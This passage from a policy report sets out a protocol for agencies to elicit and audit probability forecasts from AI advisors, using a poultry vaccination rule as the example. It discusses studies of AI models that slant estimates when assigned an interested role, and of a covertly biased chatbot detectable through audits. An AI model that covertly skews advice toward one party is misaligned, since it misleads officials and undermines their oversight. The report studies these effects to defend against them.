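An official who knows an advisor's role can tell which way the advice may lean but not how far, and so may discount it too much. Suppose the official gives the poultry rule a 40% chance of working, and a neutral advisor's evidence would raise that to 60%. An advisor for the vaccine maker argues for 80%. If disclosure halves the advisor's influence, the official ends at 60%, the same as with the neutral advisor. But if the role had raised the advisor's figure only to 65%, halving its influence would leave the official at 52.5%, which is further from the neutral answer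 than accepting the advice in full.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show that a warning about bias can lead people to discount good advice. They instructed ChatGPT to truthfully correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Without a warning, 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Those who read the warning also argued back more, even though the corrections reflected the consensus among economists.

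Disclosure also made human advisors exaggerate in the experiment with jars of coins. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot could not adjust to disclosure in this way because it had no information about what the users had been told. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI argues more strongly when told in its prompt that the reader knows its role.

A role can be disclosed only if someone knows it and is willing to reveal it. Smith and colleagues based their warnings on the manipulative AI's private plan for each reply, which an agency would not normally have. When they asked another model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human readers, who agreed only moderately with one another.

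People can sometimes sense a hidden aim without help. Users of Velez's covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it. But the differences were about 0.12 standard deviations, too small for any one user's suspicion to be a reliable warning. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that check whether a chatbot has begun to answer the same prompts differently. An auditor can compare many answers, unlike an official, who usually sees only one.

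## An elicitation protocol for AI advisors, step by step

An agency can combine the methods that reduced role and wording effects into one procedure for consulting an AI model. Most of the steps have some supporting evidence, but none of the experiments described so far tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the quantity and its conditions | Tested on AI, in a single case |
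| 2. Give every run the same evidence pack | Tested on AI |
| 3. Ask a neutral analyst first | Tested only on people |
| 4. Describe the client's goals as the user's, not the model's | Tested on AI; weak results outside finance |
| 5. Ask for the factual estimate separately from the advice | Tried on AI, without a proper comparison |
| 6. State probabilities in a standard form | Tested on AI |
| 7. Repeat the runs and use several base models | Tested on AI |
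| 8. Use interest roles only to collect arguments | Untested |
| 9. Have a neutral analyst estimate again | Untested in this form |
| 10. Record the prompts and the spreads | Untested |

### Preparing the question and the evidence

A vague question can mislead a whole panel, as the ransom question did, so the written question should name the event, the deadline, the data source and any conditions. For the poultry rule, it could be: "If large farms must vaccinate from January, will reported human salmonella cases be at least 20% lower two years later?" Cases could also fall without the rule, so an agency that wants to know what the rule adds also needs an estimate of how likely the same fall is without it. Murray and colleagues do the equivalent for AI risks by first estimating a baseline without AI.

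Every run then uses the same evidence pack, with web search turned off, so that a role or user profile can't affect what the model finds. The pack should leave out the requester's hopes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B forecast share price movements and measured how badly its probabilities for related events contradicted one another. The contradictions grew when the requester mentioned having savings in the company, and grew most when the requester expressed optimism or offered a gut feeling of 70%. An irrelevant remark about having had coffee that morning also made them significantly worse.

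The same experiment suggests that staff should calculate base rates themselves. The contradictions fell when the prompt included the frequencies of past price movements, but rose when it told the model to count those frequencies and start from them. Both results come from one model and one kind of question.

### Asking for the estimate

The neutral analyst goes first because an official who has already seen the industry's figure may anchor on it. The order can't influence the model, since each run starts in a fresh conversation. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used a prompt that could serve as a template, though they did not compare it with other neutral prompts. It instructs the model to give a probability, one to five reasons for each outcome and the main uncertainties, and states that the model will be scored on accuracy.

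The factual question doesn't need to mention the client. The agency can introduce the client in a second conversation, where it asks for advice, gives the AI the probability, and describes the client's goals as the user's own. Asaad and colleagues asked for the evidence score and the personal score in a single answer, so using separate conversations is a stricter version of their method that they did not test.

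Wherever the pack gives a probability, it should state the chances of success and failure in the same form, such as "protects 80% of flocks and fails in 20%". This probably matters most when success is unlikely. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

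The agency should also ask for the probability that the event will not happen. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, used this check on early AI forecasts. The check works best when the agency asks each question in a separate conversation. Andrews and Sarkar found fewer contradictions when the model gave both probabilities in one answer, but a model that sees both questions can make the numbers add up.

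The method of reading the probability also has to stay fixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B violated this rule by 0.293 when researchers took the probability from its first token and by 0.122 when it stated the probability in words.

### Repeating the runs and collecting arguments

Repeated runs can show how stable an advisor's answers are, and averaging them can also improve accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions with web search, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. The benefit depends on the model. Averaging did little for GPT-OSS-120B because it gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and its stable answers still contradicted one another.

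A limited budget is probably better spent on a second base model than on a second set of personas. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers who validate AI-simulated experts compare models first and prompts second. This fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that changing the model moved estimates more than changing the persona did.

The agency assigns interest roles only after it has collected the neutral estimates. It asks one run to argue for the vaccine maker and another for the farmers' association, and requires each to cite the evidence pack for every claim. Models should be good at this, since those tested by Pradhan and colleagues argued either side almost equally well. The agency keeps the arguments but leaves the probabilities from these runs out of its estimate, as it would with a human devil's advocate.

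A neutral analyst then reads the pack and both sets of arguments in a fresh conversation and makes a new estimate. The arguments should be about the same length, and their order should vary between runs. If the new estimate differs from the first by more than estimates normally vary between runs, staff should find the argument that caused the change and check it against the pack.

The closest evidence for this step suggests passing on reasons as well as numbers. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 its own forecasts for sets of related questions and told it to make them consistent, which worsened the Brier score by 4%. When they also supplied the reasoning behind the forecasts, the score improved by 6%. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways, and the reasoning came from a neutral forecaster, whereas advocates' arguments may mislead more than they inform.

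*Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, 2026) recommends naming one person responsible for the chatbot's use and another who checks it. It also advises public officials to record what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted, and which other ways of framing the issue they considered. Jackson and colleagues would add to this record the assumptions behind each estimate, so that staff know to reopen the estimate when an assumption fails. For the poultry rule, one such assumption might be that farmers can buy enough vaccine.

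### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Each is the average of five runs of one model on the same evidence pack, and the five answers to each prompt are within 4 points of one another.

| Role | Question | Answer | Implied chance that the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral analyst | Will it work? | 40% | 40% |
| Neutral analyst | Will it fail? | 54% | 46% |
| Regulator | Will it work? | 52% | 52% |
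| Industry adviser | Will it work? | 30% | 30% |

The role spread is 52 − 30 = 22 points. The wording gap is 46 − 40 = 6 points, and the neutral average is 43%.

A range of 4 points across five runs implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if the answers follow a bell curve. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the wording gap, and even less likely to explain the role spread.

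The wording gap means the neutral answers contradict each other. Someone could pay 40 cents for a bet that returns €1 if the rule works and 54 cents for one that returns €1 if it fails. Together the bets cost 94 cents and always return €1, for a guaranteed profit of 6 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and Andrews and Sarkar use the guaranteed profit to measure contradictions.

A gap of six points is not unusually large. The figures from Yuan and colleagues imply a typical (root-mean-square) gap of about 22 points for single runs of GPT-5.1 and 11 points for averages of ten runs.

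Averaging the two wordings to get 43% removes the contradiction but may not make the estimate more accurate. GPT-5.1's forecasts were worse on the reversed questions, scoring 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the original ones. These scores and the size of the gaps imply that the average would have scored about 0.152, no better than the original wording alone. Averaging is a reasonable convention for an agency that has no evidence about which wording its model handles better.

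A note to the decision-maker could read:

> Our best estimate is that the rule has a 43% chance of working. Two equivalent wordings gave 40% and 46%. When we told the model to act for one side, its answer ranged from 30% to 52% on the same evidence. We left those answers out of the estimate, and we would be wary of advice from a model that works for an interested party. Neither range shows how far the estimate may be from the truth.

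The note needs its last sentence because people could easily mistake 30% to 52% for a confidence interval. The role spread measures how much the assigned role can change this model's answer, whereas uncertainty about salmonella depends on the evidence. The spread also tends to grow as testers add more roles, so comparisons between models should use the same roles.

The audit matters more for the region that needs a probability above 40%. The region that needs more than 60% should reject the rule, because even the regulator's figure is too low. For the first region, the expected gain is only €3 million at 43%. It would be €12 million at 52%, but at 30% there would be an expected loss of €10 million. That region should be told that the decision is close to break-even and that rewording the question could change the recommendation.

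### Scoring the protocol on resolved questions

To test whether the protocol improves accuracy, the agency can run it on questions whose answers are already known. The outcomes must postdate the model's training data, and the evidence packs must contain only what was available on the forecast date. Yuan and colleagues also blocked prediction-market websites so the model could not copy market prices.

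The protocol should be compared with asking the plain question the same number of times, because extra runs alone can improve forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts, which improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Averaging ten ordinary runs improved it by 6.6%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The agency should compare the two methods question by question, since some events are much harder to forecast than others. It subtracts the plain method's Brier score from the protocol's on each question, then averages the differences. It then draws thousands of new samples from the same questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. If almost all of these averages are negative, the protocol's advantage probably doesn't depend on a few lucky questions.

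Detecting a small gain takes many questions. If scores on individual questions shift as much as they did in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, it would take about 520 questions for an average gain of 0.010 to equal two standard errors. No agency has that many resolved poultry rules, so an agency would have to include other questions about health, farming and regulation, and a good result on those might not carry over to salmonella.

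For a sample of questions, the agency should also run the protocol once for each of two opposing clients. The final factual estimates should differ no more than they do between repeated runs for the same client. This tests the protocol as a whole, including whether one side's arguments sway the neutral analyst.

### Why stable answers are not enough

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a model that always says 50% passes the reversal check and the rewording test. An agency that chose its advisor by stability alone would therefore pick that model over a biased advisor that could be much more useful. For example, an advisor whose forecasts are all 25% or 75% and are well calibrated has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. If a role then pushes every forecast 11 points in the same direction, the score worsens by 0.11², to about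 0.20, which is still better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Some checks can detect the 50% model before any outcomes are known. The probability that the government adopts the rule, multiplied by the probability that cases fall if it does, should equal the probability that both happen. A model that answers 50% to all three fails, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters who did well on this check also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the reversal check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

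Another check is to change something that should affect the estimate. Murray and colleagues made the attackers in a scenario more capable or the defences stronger, and checked that the AI's estimates moved in the right direction. In the poultry example, the agency could add an imaginary third study that favours the rule 3 to 1. If the study is independent of the others, a neutral estimate of 40% should rise to about 67%. If the estimate stays near 40%, the model isn't using the new evidence.

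The checks also become less informative once someone optimises for them. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass certain checks, the forecasts did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. An agency should therefore withhold some of its test questions from whoever builds the advisor.

### Costs and objections

With three base models and five runs per prompt, the protocol takes about 100 model calls per question. Running them takes little effort compared with human elicitation, which according to Murray and colleagues can take up to a month of part-time work from scarce experts for a single risk model. Most of the effort is staff time spent writing the question, assembling the pack and checking the arguments. A full audit makes sense for a national rule but not for a routine query, where the neutral question in both wordings may be enough.

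One objection is that the protocol narrows the range of arguments. A farmers' consultant may notice that small vet practices can't vaccinate a million birds by January, while a neutral analyst may not. The protocol collects arguments from interest roles to prevent this, but the models playing those roles all read the same pack, so neither side can raise a fact that the pack leaves out. Asking the real farmers' association what is missing would probably add more than another persona would.

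A more serious objection is that the "neutral" analyst may itself be slanted. Without an assigned role, most of the models tested by Kunkel and colleagues expressed greener views than the average German. Asaad and colleagues note that because they measure only differences from the neutral score, a constant error in that score cancels out. This makes their comparisons between roles more reliable, but the error can't be detected from such comparisons. If every answer in the worked audit were 15 points too low, the role spread would still be 22 points and the wording gap 6.

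Outcomes can reveal this kind of slant. If the neutral analyst gives new regulations an average 43% chance of success and only 30% succeed, the analyst is probably too optimistic about them. When there are too few outcomes to judge by, the agency could show the neutral prompt to both sides and settle their objections before anyone sees an answer. This would not remove a slant that comes from the model's training.

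The wording of the question can also slant the answer. In an example from Helming and Marsh, a chatbot asked for the "best" way to reduce traffic takes "best" to mean most efficient and recommends congestion charges. When asked how to limit costs for low-income commuters, it recommends public transport. Helming and Marsh suggest that officials write down the interests and trade-offs they see before consulting the chatbot, so that a reviewer can tell what the chatbot changed.

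Using several base models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same errors. Suppose each of three models is typically wrong by 15 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 9 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by about 13 points, and even the average of ten such models would be wrong by 12. Helming and Marsh advise treating similar chatbot answers as "shared influence" rather than consensus.

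An agency can use resolved questions to estimate how correlated the models' errors are, but the estimate will be too high, because a surprising outcome makes every forecast look wrong at once. It would learn more by checking whether the models relied on the same mistaken claim when all of them were confidently wrong.
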